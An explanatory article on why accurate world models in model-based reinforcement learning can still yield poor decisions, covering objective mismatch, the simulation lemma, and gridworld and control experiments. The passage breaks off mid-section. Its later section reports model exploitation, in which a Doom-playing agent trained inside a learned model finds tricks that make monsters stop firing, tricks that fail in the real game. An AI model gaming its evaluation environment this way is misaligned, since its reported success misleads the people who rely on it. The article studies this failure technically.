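# Why accurate predictive world models can still produce poor decisions

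## World models, planners and how prediction error reaches a decision

A world model predicts the next states, and often the rewards, that follow from an agent's actions. Robots, game-playing programs and software agents use world models to compare courses of action before acting, which usually takes fewer resources and is safer than trying each one out. Developers mostly train these models to predict accurately, and often judge them by their accuracy too. Yet accurate predictions don't guarantee good decisions, and an agent can choose well even when its model's predictions are far off.

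The term "world model" has several meanings. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, note that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how its generated frames look, while a researcher in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to act from rewards) asks whether it improves performance on a task. The second meaning is the relevant one for decisions, and it requires a model that takes actions as an input. Such a model can predict what follows a left turn and also what would have followed a right turn. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists action input among the properties that separate world models from other predictive models.

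### The agent's loop

At each step, a robot delivering parcels in a warehouse is in some *state* (its position, its battery charge, the parcels it carries) and takes an *action*. The state then changes, possibly with some randomness, and the robot receives a *reward*, say 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The *return* is the total reward over time, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by g^t. The discount g lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1−g), which is 100 when g = 0.99. Researchers also call 1/(1−g) the effective horizon because it is roughly how many steps ahead still matter. The *value* of a policy is its average return.

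The robot starts without knowing how the warehouse will respond to its actions, so it has to learn this from data. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the basic procedure as a loop:

1. The agent acts in the environment and stores each transition: the state, the action, the reward and the next state.
2. A training procedure adjusts the model, usually so that it gives the recorded next states the highest possible probability.
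3. The agent uses the model to improve its policy, then returns to step 1.

Step 2 optimises prediction and step 3 optimises return, a difference that researchers call objective mismatch.

An agent can use its world model to train a policy on imagined experience, as the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes, or it can use a *planner*, a procedure that tries out candidate actions inside the model and picks the one that scores best. A typical planner uses the model to predict the outcomes of a few hundred candidate action sequences over a fixed number of steps. It scores each sequence by adding up the discounted predicted rewards, plus an estimate of the last predicted state's value to account for later rewards. The agent carries out the start of the best-scoring sequence, then plans again from the state it reaches.

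Chu and colleagues keep the world model and the planner strictly separate. The model is descriptive because it approximates how the environment responds, and the planner is normative because it chooses actions. An agent can fail because the model's dynamics are wrong or because the planner's objective or search is wrong, and a single success rate for the whole system doesn't distinguish these causes.

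Three measures of failure recur below. *One-step error* is the distance between the predicted next state and the actual one, starting from a true state. Where the environment is random, the model predicts a probability for each next state, and a common distance is *total variation*, the share of the probability that would have to move to other states to match the true probabilities. *Rollout error* compares predictions with actual outcomes over a *rollout*, a sequence of predicted steps in which each prediction becomes the next input, so errors can compound. *Regret* is the return that an agent loses by acting on the model's predictions instead of taking the best available action. Predictions affect regret only through the action they lead the agent to choose.

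### Order and distance

Suppose an agent has two actions, truly worth 10 and 9, and two models to choose from.

| | True value | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 10 | 9.4 | 15 |
| Second action | 9 | 9.6 | 14 |
| Average error | | 0.6 | 5 |
| Action picked | | second | first |
| Regret | | 1 | 0 |

Model A is more than eight times as accurate as model B, but the agent that uses model A picks the worse action. Model B overestimates both actions by the same amount, so it still ranks the better one higher. A choice depends on the order of the predicted values, while error measures their distance from the true values, so neither low error nor correct ranking guarantees the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes the same distinction between cardinal measures of a model, which concern the size of its errors, and ordinal measures, which concern whether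 it ranks policies in their true order.

A model is sure to rank two actions correctly if its error on each is less than half the true gap between their values. Here the gap is 1, so errors below 0.5 could not reverse the order. Model A's errors of 0.6 are slightly above that limit, and because they are in opposite directions, they add up to 1.2, which is enough to reverse it. The same errors would not change the choice if the actions were worth 10 and 5.

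The effect of a prediction error on a decision therefore depends on its size relative to the gap. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) analyzes this for a greedy agent, one that always takes the action with the highest estimated value. When the gap is large compared with the noise in the estimates, the agent rarely errs. When the gap is tiny, it errs often but loses little, because the two actions are nearly as good as each other. Most of the loss occurs when the gap and the noise are of similar size and neither is small. However, errors also spread from state to state as the agent computes values, so a much worse action can look best if it leads to a region where the estimates are badly inflated. Experiments in *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) support the general point that the gap matters, since changing how an agent computes values to widen the gaps significantly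 improved the performance of greedy policies.

The table gives the models' errors in units of value, but actual world models make errors about states. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves with two small constructions that the same separation holds for errors about states. In the first, one action reaches a good state with probability 50% and the other with probability 49%, but the model gives the second action 51%. The total-variation error is only 0.02, yet the agent picks the wrong action. The construction works for any error, however small. In the second, each next state has two features, only one of which affects the reward. The model always predicts that feature correctly and the other incorrectly. Its total-variation error is 1, the largest possible, yet every policy has exactly the same value in the model as in reality.

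In the first construction, the agent loses only one percentage point of its chance of reaching the good state, so the regret depends on how much that state is worth. If it gives a single reward of 1, the regret is 0.01. If it leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, with g = 0.99, the regret is about 1. Zhu and colleagues also show that a model can be accurate enough to compare one pair of actions but not another in the same task. An error of a few percentage points cannot reverse the ranking of two actions with 25% and 75% chances of success, but it can easily do so when both chances are near 25%.

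It is now a standard observation that a planner needs its options ranked in the correct order, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) states this as a requirement for planning with world models. Some recent work measures ranking separately from prediction error. *Relational Learning as World Modeling* (2026) varied how much recorded behaviour its model, TabWM, received as context, and had the model rank candidate action sequences. Most of the improvement in the selected candidate had appeared by 16 recorded executions. One-step prediction kept improving with more, but in that task the extra accuracy did little to improve choices. *MA-WAM* (2026), which plans for several agents at once, tested its model in five settings on pairs of options from the same starting state. The model put the better option first in 58% to 74% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Choosing by the model's scores reduced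 normalised regret to 0.37 on average, from 0.52 for random choice. The scores were therefore useful but far from reliable, which rollout error alone would not have shown.

### When accuracy is enough

The usual justification for training on accuracy is a theorem, the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the original version for an algorithm that explores an unknown environment and has to know when it has seen enough of it. They showed that if every transition probability and every average reward in the model is close enough to the truth, then every policy earns nearly the same discounted return in the model as in reality. Later authors restated the condition in terms of total variation. In that form, with rewards between 0 and 1 that the model predicts correctly, and a one-step error of at most e in every state, a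 policy's value in the model is off by at most

g·e/(1−g)².

The proof is short. Let D be the largest gap, over all states, between the policy's value in the model and its value in reality. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus g times the average value of the next state. The rewards agree, so the gap has two sources. First, the model sends a share e of the probability to the wrong next states. No two states can differ in value by more than 1/(1−g), so this contributes at most g·e/(1−g). Second, the model's value for the next state is itself off by up to D, which contributes at most g·D. Together,

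D ≤ g·e/(1−g) + g·D,

and solving for D gives the bound. One factor of 1/(1−g) reflects how much a single wrong turn can cost, and the other reflects the chance to take a wrong turn at every step.

The lemma guarantees that value error vanishes as prediction error does, but it guarantees much less for models with ordinary amounts of error, especially when the horizon is long. Suppose a model misplaces one percent of the probability at each step, so e = 0.01. With g = 0.99, the bound on value error is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99, which excludes almost nothing because the highest possible value is 100. With g = 0.9, which gives a shorter horizon, the same model has an informative bound of 0.9 on a scale of 10.

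Part of the trouble lies in the proof. It charges the model a fresh one percent at every step, and over a long horizon the charges add up to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the predicted and true distributions over states still overlap. Each step preserves at least a share 1−e of the overlap, so with e = 0.01 at least 90% remains after ten steps and at least 37% after a hundred. Adding this up over time gives a bound of

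1/(1−g) − 1/(1−g(1−e)),

or about 49.7 in the example, half the older figure. No better bound is possible from the same assumptions, because Lobel and Parr exhibit a case that reaches it. In reality the agent stays forever in a state that pays 1 per step, and in the model it has a one percent chance per step of slipping into a state that pays nothing, ever. The true value is 100 and the predicted value is about 50. The agent in this example has no decision to make, so a value error of 50 costs it nothing.

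The guarantee is weaker still for regret, the quantity that matters for decisions. Even if the planner finds the policy with the highest value in the model, the model may underestimate the best policy's value by D and overestimate the chosen policy's value by D, so the regret can reach 2D. In the two-action table, this limit is 1.2 for model A, where the actual regret is 1, and 10 for model B, where the actual regret is 0. In the example with g = 0.99, even the tight bound allows a regret of 99.5 out of 100. Guaranteeing a regret of no more than 1 would require reducing the one-step error to about 1 in 20,000. The alternative is to plan less far ahead. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the tight bound to calculate a safe horizon. Within it, a policy that is better than another by more than a chosen margin in the model cannot be worse by more than that margin in reality. For an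 error of 0.01 and a margin of 1, the effective horizon is 11 steps.

These are worst cases, and a weak guarantee is no evidence that an agent will do badly. The lemma treats all states alike, whereas an error affects a policy's return only if the policy reaches the state where it occurs and the wrong next state differs in value from the right one. Zhu and colleagues show that the gap between predicted and real return exactly equals a sum of one-step errors, each measured by its effect on value and averaged over the situations the policy meets. *Memphis* (2026) applies a version of the lemma to a simulated task for AI agents and likewise weights each error by how often the agent reaches the state where it occurs. It does not estimate the one-step errors, so its bound has no numerical value. In practice, the lemma often serves more as a reason to care about certain errors than as a calculation.

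The weighting also reveals a gap in the argument for training on accuracy. Developers measure error on data recorded under an earlier policy. Wei and colleagues quote a version of the lemma with two terms, one for the model's error on the situations that the old policy visited and one for how far the new policy departs from the old. Low error on the recorded data keeps only the first term small. Keeping the second small means staying close to the old policy, even though the goal is to improve on it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) also concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that, because the bound is already as tight as it can be, progress has to come from changing what the model learns to do.

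The planner can also contribute to poor decisions. Zhu and colleagues split regret into the loss the same planner would suffer if it used the true environment instead of the model, and the additional effect of using the model. The second part can be negative because a model's mistakes sometimes compensate for a weak planner. Zhu and colleagues also prove that nobody can in general recover this split by observing the agent, however many episodes they record. The model may be exactly right about everything the agent did, while the split may depend on actions the agent never tried. Separating the two causes requires an intervention, such as running the planner on the true dynamics.

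No such diagnosis is necessary when the model and the planning are perfect and the reward is the right one. A perfect model gives each policy the same score it would get in reality, and perfect planning finds the policy with the highest score. If the score measures the right reward, that policy is the best one available and the regret is zero. Each of the following cases drops one of these conditions.

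## Equal prediction error, unequal control: cartpole, half-cheetah and a gridworld

A learned model always contains some error, so the condition of a perfect model is the first to fail in practice. It would still be convenient if the more accurate of two imperfect models were usually the better one to act on. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on two simulated control tasks, and their paper gave objective mismatch its name. In the agents they studied, model training maximises the log-likelihood of the recorded data, which is the sum, over all transitions, of

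log p(next state | state, action).

This sum does not include the reward, which the planner maximises separately. An error that would make a robot fall counts no more in training than an equally large error that does not affect it.

Control engineers knew about this problem long before it had this name. *Identification for Control* (Gevers, 2005) gives the example of a system whose output decays toward zero unless something keeps pushing it (1/(s+1) in control notation), and a model that leaves out the decay (1/s). Under a constant push of 1, the real output levels off at 1 while the predicted output grows without limit, so after ten time units the prediction is about ten times the real output. But if a controller pushes with 100 times the remaining distance to a target, the real output settles at 100/101 of the target and the predicted output settles exactly on it, at nearly the same speed.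 The feedback is so strong that the missing decay makes little difference, so an engineer could design this controller using the model even though it predicts badly without feedback.

In the reverse case, the best-fitting model produces a poor controller. This can happen when no model in the available class matches the truth. In *Reinforcement Learning with Misspecified Model Classes* (2013), Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues point out that the model with the least prediction error may then not lead to the best policy, even with unlimited data and computation. They searched instead for the model whose policy had the highest estimated return. That model often beat the maximum-likelihood model on two simulated benchmarks and on a physical device, a thin plate that has to stay pointed into a current of water. In *Mismatched No More* (2022), Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues explain both cases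 by which states the agent visits. It may seek out the few states in which an accurate model is wrong, or act in ways that never expose the errors of an inaccurate one.

### Thousands of models on two control tasks

In cartpole, a cart moves along a track to keep a hinged pole upright, and the highest reward is about 180. In half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for running. Lambert and colleagues collected 1,000 cartpole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models from runs of PETS, a standard method. Its models are neural networks that output a probability distribution over the next state, and its planner repeatedly draws new action sequences near the best ones so far.

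Lambert and colleagues compared each model's reward with its log-likelihood on three kinds of data. Expert data came from high-scoring runs, and on-policy data came from PETS's own runs. The third kind covered the whole range of states and actions, with an even grid of 16,807 points for cartpole and 200,000 random points for half-cheetah. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that reward rises consistently as likelihood rises, and 0 would mean that the two are unrelated.

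| Data used to compute likelihood | Cartpole | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| On-policy | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Whole range | −0.06 | 0.19 |

On cartpole, the correlation between likelihood and reward weakened once the data went beyond expert trajectories, and it vanished on the grid data. Lambert and colleagues present this as the general trend, but half-cheetah doesn't follow it, since its lowest correlation is on expert data. They link that result to early trials in which the robot failed and could not recover, splitting the models into two clusters. Both tasks support the weaker claim that likelihood is an unreliable guide to reward.

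The cartpole pattern arises partly because a working controller keeps the pole close to upright and rarely enters most of the grid, so the model's accuracy there has little effect on the controller's reward. Likelihood also correlated slightly better with reward when Lambert and colleagues computed it on whole trajectories instead of shuffled single transitions, where one outlier can dominate a batch. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) raises the same concern about models that generate images, and calls the reliance on image and video quality scores a new instance of objective mismatch.

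Reward can also fall during training while a model's likelihood is still improving. On the cartpole grid data, the reward of the probabilistic models peaked and then declined, although their validation error was still improving slowly after 500 passes through the data. A developer who kept the version with the lowest validation error would therefore have discarded an earlier version that achieved higher reward.

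Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, found a more dramatic example in a newer design of recurrent world model. They trained it on 872 episodes of people piloting a simulated lunar lander. In one training run, the planner's average return peaked at 153 around epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380, while the validation loss kept improving. Other runs did not collapse, and the outcome could differ even between runs with identical data and settings. They screened 108 statistics computable from the model and the recorded data without letting the agent act, but none reliably predicted a collapse. Earlier versions of their paper had proposed a statistic for this purpose, but they withdrew the claim.

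### A small change to the last layer

Lambert and colleagues tested how far the reward can fall without any loss of likelihood, which correlations don't measure. They started from a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and had a log-likelihood of 4.827 on its on-policy validation data. They then used a search algorithm to adjust only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the reward as low as possible, with a large penalty if the likelihood dropped. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. Along an expert trajectory, the plans from the original and altered models looked much alike, apart from a spike at one time step.

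A bad model with excellent likelihood can therefore lie very close to a good one. The lunar lander runs are better evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a model, because they were not steered toward failure. The likelihood in the cartpole test was also measured on states that the original controller had visited. The altered model may have led the controller into states that the validation data hardly covered, a common problem when a new policy is judged by an old policy's data.

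### Weighting the data by relevance

If a model has limited capacity, using it on states that the controller will never see seems wasteful. In cartpole, the agent learned the task more slowly when Lambert and colleagues added irrelevant data to the training set, in the form of up to 20,000 transitions of random early movement.

The proposed remedy keeps the usual loss but weights each transition by its distance from the optimal trajectory. The weight shrinks exponentially, from full on the trajectory to almost zero at the edge of the grid. With small training sets, the agent reached a given reward with less data, but results became more variable with larger ones. Performance declined when the training points all lay too close to the optimal trajectory, because the controller picks its actions with some randomness and needs a model that still works when it strays.

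To weight the data this way, the developer must already know the optimal trajectory, and a developer who knows it has little need for a planner. Lambert and colleagues considered using each state's reward as the weight instead, since it is readily available, but they expected this to put too much weight on states near the goal and too little on the path leading there.

Later methods avoid the circularity by measuring distance from the current policy. Wei and colleagues describe PDML, which stores the agent's past policies and gives more weight to data from those that resemble the current one. It was designed to address the finding that a model trained evenly on all the data makes larger errors on the most recent data, which matter most for the next decision. TOM instead estimates how likely the current policy is to produce each recorded transition and weights the data accordingly. In simulated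 robot tasks, TOM learned from less data than PDML and reached higher final rewards. Both methods favour situations that the agent is likely to meet, but they still treat every feature of the state alike within a situation.

### A gridworld with known relevance

The cartpole and half-cheetah models differed in many ways, so their results don't prove that the location of the errors caused the differences in reward. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built an 8-by-8 gridworld where they could move error from one part of the state to another while keeping the total fixed. The grid has a wall with a single door. An agent has 60 steps to pick up a key on the west side, open the door and reach a goal beyond it. The best route takes 11 to 13 steps.

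Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them matter: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, a flag for carrying the key and a flag for the open door. The other six are distractors, which affect neither the reward nor the six relevant numbers. One bit stays the same throughout an episode, another flips at every step, and two pairs of coordinates move at random.

The relevant part of this world has only 16,384 states, few enough for Wang and colleagues to compute the exact value of each one under the best policy. They define the relevance of a dimension as the average change in that value when the dimension alone changes. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights run from 0.29 for the agent's horizontal position down to 0.10 for the door flag, and every distractor gets exactly 0. Decision-relevant prediction error, or DRPE, compares a ten-step rollout with the true outcome of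 the same actions. At each step it adds up

w × (predicted value − actual value)²

over the dimensions, where w is a dimension's weight, and then averages over the steps and over many starting states. Total error is the same quantity with a weight of 1/12 on every dimension. Wang and colleagues also use a simpler DRPE that weights the six relevant dimensions equally, and the figures below are of this simpler kind.

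The evaluation covered 55 models. Forty-eight of them used the true rules of the world and added random noise to each predicted state, combining eight noise levels on the relevant dimensions with six on the distractors. The other seven were neural networks trained on recorded transitions. Every model used the same type of planner, which tries all action sequences up to a fixed depth (four moves for the noise models, two for the networks) and replans after every move.

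Across all 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for relevant error. A value of −1 would mean that less error always went with more success. Among the 48 noise models alone, the figures were −0.32 and −0.98. Four of those models illustrate the difference:

| Noise on relevant dimensions | Noise on distractors | Total error | Relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
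| 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.152 | 0.235 | 37% |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |

The relevant noise is measured in grid cells per step, and the distractor noise is on a scale where each dimension runs from 0 to 1. Two models with total errors of 0.151 and 0.152 succeed 97% and 37% of the time. Another model does as well as the one with no added noise, despite having twelve times its total error. Even the model with no added noise has some error, because the distractors that move at random are unpredictable.

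### How much of the result is built in

The planner's design guarantees much of this result. It applies the true reward rule to the predicted states and looks up the exact value of the last one in a table, using only the six relevant numbers, rounded to whole cells, so errors on the distractors can't affect its choices. At each level of relevant noise, the success rate is therefore the same for all six levels of distractor noise, as Wang and colleagues prove it must be. They concede that it is "true by definition" that decisions depend on decision-relevant state. A planner with a learned reward model might respond to background features that merely correlate with reward, and errors on those features could then lead to worse decisions.

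The weak correlation for total error (−0.25) also depends on the choice of noise levels. The highest level of distractor noise adds about 1.84 to a model's total error, whereas the highest level of relevant noise adds about 0.12. Most of the spread in total error therefore comes from distractor noise, which cannot affect control. Among the eight models without distractor noise, total error and relevant error produce the same ranking. The correlation would have been much stronger in a collection of models with smaller distractor errors.

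The −0.98 has a similar problem. Each noise model applies a single noise level to all six relevant dimensions, so the errors in those dimensions rise and fall together. Wang and colleagues got the same −0.98 when they scored the carrying flag alone. Equal weights work as well as exact ones here for the same reason, so this result gives little support to their suggestion that a yes-or-no list of relevant dimensions is generally enough. In the model with the most relevant noise and no distractor noise, the two flags make up about 96% of the relevant error, so the score barely reflects errors in the four coordinates.

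The experiments still show that equal total error can go with a 60-point difference in success, and they give some information about how relevant errors turn into failures. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that, in trained models, correcting the smaller part of the error improved the choice of actions more than correcting the larger part in six of 16 combinations of model and task.

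Success in the gridworld stays at 97% up to a noise level of 0.1 cells per step, then falls to 85% at 0.2, 69% at 0.25 and 37% at 0.35. Rounding explains the flat part, because a coordinate that is off by less than half a cell usually still rounds to the right one. Over four imagined steps, independent noise builds up to twice its one-step standard deviation, so a coordinate that starts in the middle of a cell rounds to the wrong cell about 1% of the time with noise of 0.1 per step and nearly half the time with noise of 0.35. Deeper planning gives noise more steps to build up. When Wang and colleagues varied the depth from one move to four, relevant noise did more harm the further the planner looked ahead, and noise too small to matter in shallow planning became harmful in deep planning.

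### Other tasks and rare events

A feature that is irrelevant to one task can be decisive in another. In a second task in the same grid, the constant bit determines which of two cells is the goal, and the other cell becomes a hazard that ends the episode with a reward of −1. Wang and colleagues compared a model with noise on this bit to a model with equally strong noise on the flipping bit. The models' total errors were 0.310 and 0.333, respectively. Both succeeded 97% of the time on the original task. On the new task, the model with noise on the constant bit succeeded 82% of the time, and 35 of its 240 episodes ended in the hazard. The other model still succeeded 97% of the time.

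Wang and colleagues describe this as a reversal of rankings, which is a little too strong, because the models were tied before the task changed. Still, the model with the lower total error became the worse one to plan with, and no score computed without knowledge of the task could have predicted that. Lambert and colleagues found a related limit on cartpole. Models trained on runs that aimed for the middle of the track also worked for nearby targets, but less well for distant ones, because there was little training data there.

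The neural networks in the gridworld study show a weakness in relevant error itself. Wang and colleagues trained one network on 12,000 random moves, in which the agent seldom picked up the key. When the agent picks up the key, the carrying flag becomes 1, but this network predicted 0.19. The door rule treats anything below 0.5 as no key, so every imagined route through the door seemed to fail. In every episode, the agent wandered around the west side until time ran out.

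The network never succeeded, but its average errors did not reveal the problem. Its mean error on the carrying flag was 0.070, lower than the 0.080 of a network trained on a mixture of expert and random moves, because pickups are too rare to affect the mean much. Its errors on the six relevant dimensions averaged about 0.015, and noise models with a relevant error of that size succeeded 97% of the time.

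Among the seven networks in the main comparison, both kinds of error had a rank correlation of +0.43 with success, so higher error tended to go with better planning. Seven networks are too few for the sign to be strong evidence, especially since they were trained on different amounts of data. The network with the lowest relevant error, 0.011, succeeded only 4% of the time. Its training ignored the distractors, but it still took them as inputs, and during rollouts its predictions drifted away from anything in its training data. The best network succeeded 79% of the time. Its training gave extra weight to the moments when the agent picks up the key or opens the door, but an evenly weighted network reached 75%, a difference well within the experiment's uncertainty.

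### Finding out what is relevant

Wang and colleagues built the gridworld, so they knew which dimensions mattered. They also tried to estimate the weights as a developer without that knowledge would have to. They learned an approximate value function from exploratory data and a learned model, then measured how much its output changed when they altered each dimension. The estimates put 39–42% of the weight on distractors and had a correlation of only 0.09 with the true weights of the six relevant dimensions. Relevant error computed with these estimates had a correlation of −0.24 with success, so it predicted success no better than total error did.

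A single mistake in the list of relevant dimensions can do much of the same damage. When Wang and colleagues wrongly included the constant bit, the correlation among the noise models weakened from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out relevant dimensions did not weaken it, but only because the errors on all six rise and fall together in these models. The squared difference between the true values of the predicted and actual states also reached −0.98 without any list, but it requires the exact value function. Value-aware losses, which train a model on errors of this kind, have to estimate that function.

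Wang and colleagues conclude that with sparse rewards and unfamiliar data, estimating what matters is as hard as the original modelling problem. This may be too pessimistic for other settings. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) have the model learn what matters during training, without explicit weights. In their example, a self-driving car has to model traffic lights but not the leaves on the trees, whereas a model trained to reconstruct images gets equal credit for both.

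The method, VIBES, compresses the agent's observations into a small internal state that has to predict the reward and the next internal state. During training, a second network receives the full history and is trained to predict the next internal state better than the model can. If it succeeds, the compression has discarded something useful, and training pushes the model to keep it. This objective does not penalise the model for keeping the leaves too. Only the limited capacity of the internal state discourages that, so experiments have to test whether the distractors disappear.

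On a set of standard control tasks with distracting visuals, VIBES had the highest mean return of the methods compared. It also performed well on a simulated 100-link swimming robot, where the observations were 401 numbers and no images. In robotic manipulation against realistic indoor scenes, it did not differ significantly from DreamerV3, a leading method based on reconstruction, but used less than a third as many parameters.

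## Policies that exploit a model's mistakes: the simulated Doom agent

In the gridworld, one network's mistake about the key made every good route look impossible. A mistake that makes a bad plan look good can do more harm, because a search for high predicted returns favors that plan. Researchers call it model exploitation when a policy scores well in the model because of the model's mistakes but does badly in reality.

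Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) give the best-known example in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. They trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of the video game Doom, using the research platform VizDoom.

### The monsters that stopped firing

The agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from the other side of a room. It earns one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100 steps, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the agent averages more than 750 points over 100 episodes.

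Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second to predict the 64 numbers for the next frame and whether the agent would die. Since the reward is survival, these predictions could replace the game. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a small policy, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside the model to survive as long as possible.

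In early trials, the policy learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all in some episodes. If a fireball did begin to form, the agent moved in a way that made it vanish. No such trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such policies usually reach states unlike the training data, where the model is wrong. The policy also received the model's internal state as an input, which gave it something like access to the game engine's memory and made such tricks easier to find.

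Their remedy was to make the simulation more random. The model doesn't predict a single next frame but a probability distribution with several peaks, so that it can represent distinct events, such as a monster firing or holding still. A setting called the *temperature* controls how the simulation draws from this distribution. Near 0 it almost always takes the likeliest outcome, at 1 it follows the learned probabilities, and above 1 it exaggerates the randomness. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy at each of five temperatures and then tested it in the real game:

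| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

A random policy scores 210 in the real game. The two policies with nearly perfect scores in the model therefore did slightly worse in the real game than a random policy.

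The failure at a temperature of 0.10 differs from the fireball trick because it comes from a danger missing from the simulation, not from a loophole the policy found. A longer version of the paper, *World Models* (not the 2026 survey of the same name), explains that at this temperature the simulation never switches to the less likely outcome in which a monster fires. Since no monster fires whatever the agent does, almost any policy gets a perfect score, and none has a reason to dodge.

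Raising the temperature brought the fireballs back. It also made tricks harder to find, since a trick that relies on one exact response from the model fails when that response varies. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulated game was harder than the real one, and the policy did better in the real game than in the simulation. At 1.30, the simulation was too difficult to learn much from, and the real score fell, although it varied less from episode to episode.

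The added randomness did not correct the model's errors, such as its failure to keep track of the number of monsters. Ha and Schmidhuber also needed the real game to find the best temperature, because the scores in the model fall steadily from the top of the table to the bottom, with no peak at 1.15.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

A model's mistakes can mislead a planner that manipulates nothing and just picks the plan with the highest score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for people who choose between projects by their estimated values. Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate of the chosen option tends to be too high.

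Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that are in fact equally good, and the model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. The winner is then just the plan with the luckiest error. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average size of the largest of n such errors, in standard deviations:

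(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

This gives 1.5 for ten plans and 3.2 for 1,000. The errors of all 1,000 plans still average about zero, and a typical error is about one standard deviation in size. Neither the average nor the typical size describes the error of the plan the agent will carry out.

The effect can occur even when errors aren't normally distributed and plans aren't equally good. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen plan scores at least as high as the truly best plan. The truly best plan's score equals its true value on average, and that value is at least as high as the chosen plan's true value. So on average, the chosen plan's score can't be lower than its true value. The overestimate shrinks when the plans differ widely in value, because the best plan then usually gets the highest score despite the errors. It also shrinks when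 the plans share their errors, as in the two-action example, where model B overrated both actions equally.

An inflated score does not necessarily lead to a bad decision. If the 1,000 plans are equally good, the chosen plan does worse than predicted, but the agent loses nothing by choosing it. When the plans differ, more search can even help. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* considers scores and true values that are normally distributed and correlated. As the number of candidates grows, the top-scoring one becomes less likely to be the best, but its average true value keeps rising. More search generally makes decisions worse only if the model is much more wrong about some plans than about others.

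Suppose the model scores almost every plan exactly, and these plans have values spread evenly between 0 and 10. One plan in 1,000 leads to a situation that the model gets badly wrong, so that it predicts 20 where the real value is 0. The average error over all plans is only 0.02. A planner that draws plans at random and picks the highest score would get these results on average:

| Plans compared | Predicted value of the chosen plan | Real value |
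|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 16.3 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 0.0 |

A planner that compares ten plans rarely comes across a bad one that the model overrates, but a planner that uses the same model to compare 10,000 almost always does, and then chooses it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves that a similar failure can occur even when the model is accurate and well calibrated on randomised historical data. In its constructed example, the treatment that looks best has a real benefit of zero, because optimising moves the choice to a region where data are sparse.

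Work on robot hands shows the same pattern. *DexWAC* (2026) adapted a world model with only 50 recorded executions per task, too few to cover every way a hand can touch an object. As training went on, policies could come to favour imagined outcomes that were physically impossible. The problem was especially pronounced when the system generated several proposals, 32 in this case, and picked the highest-scoring one. If all 32 were equally good and their scores had independent normal errors, the winner's score would be too high by about two standard deviations of that error.

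A world model's errors need not average zero either. A model trained mainly on successful demonstrations can keep predicting success when a policy starts to fail. *GroundedDream* (2026) ran several versions of a robot policy in world models and in a simulator, and found that two of the models systematically overestimated success, especially for the weaker versions. This made the gaps between good and bad policies look smaller than they were.

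Smith and Winkler recommend mixing each estimate with a prior expectation, which removes the bias if the probabilities are right. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply those probabilities. Also, if all the estimates are equally noisy and share the same prior, the correction moves them toward the same value without changing their order. The agent then has more realistic expectations but makes the same choice. To choose better, it has to know which estimates are less reliable, which is why offline reinforcement learning uses uncertainty penalties.

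An agent that optimises hard does not always visibly exploit its model's mistakes. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns when an agent had to swing up a two-link pendulum. It attributes this to a short prediction horizon and to replanning at every step, but it measured these differences on only one task.

### Why some reversal is almost unavoidable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* examines mathematically whether a sufficiently good model is safe from exploitation. It defines a model as exploitable if one policy is strictly better than another in the model but strictly worse in reality. Because this definition depends only on the order of the policies, model A in the two-action example is exploitable, while the far less accurate model B is not.

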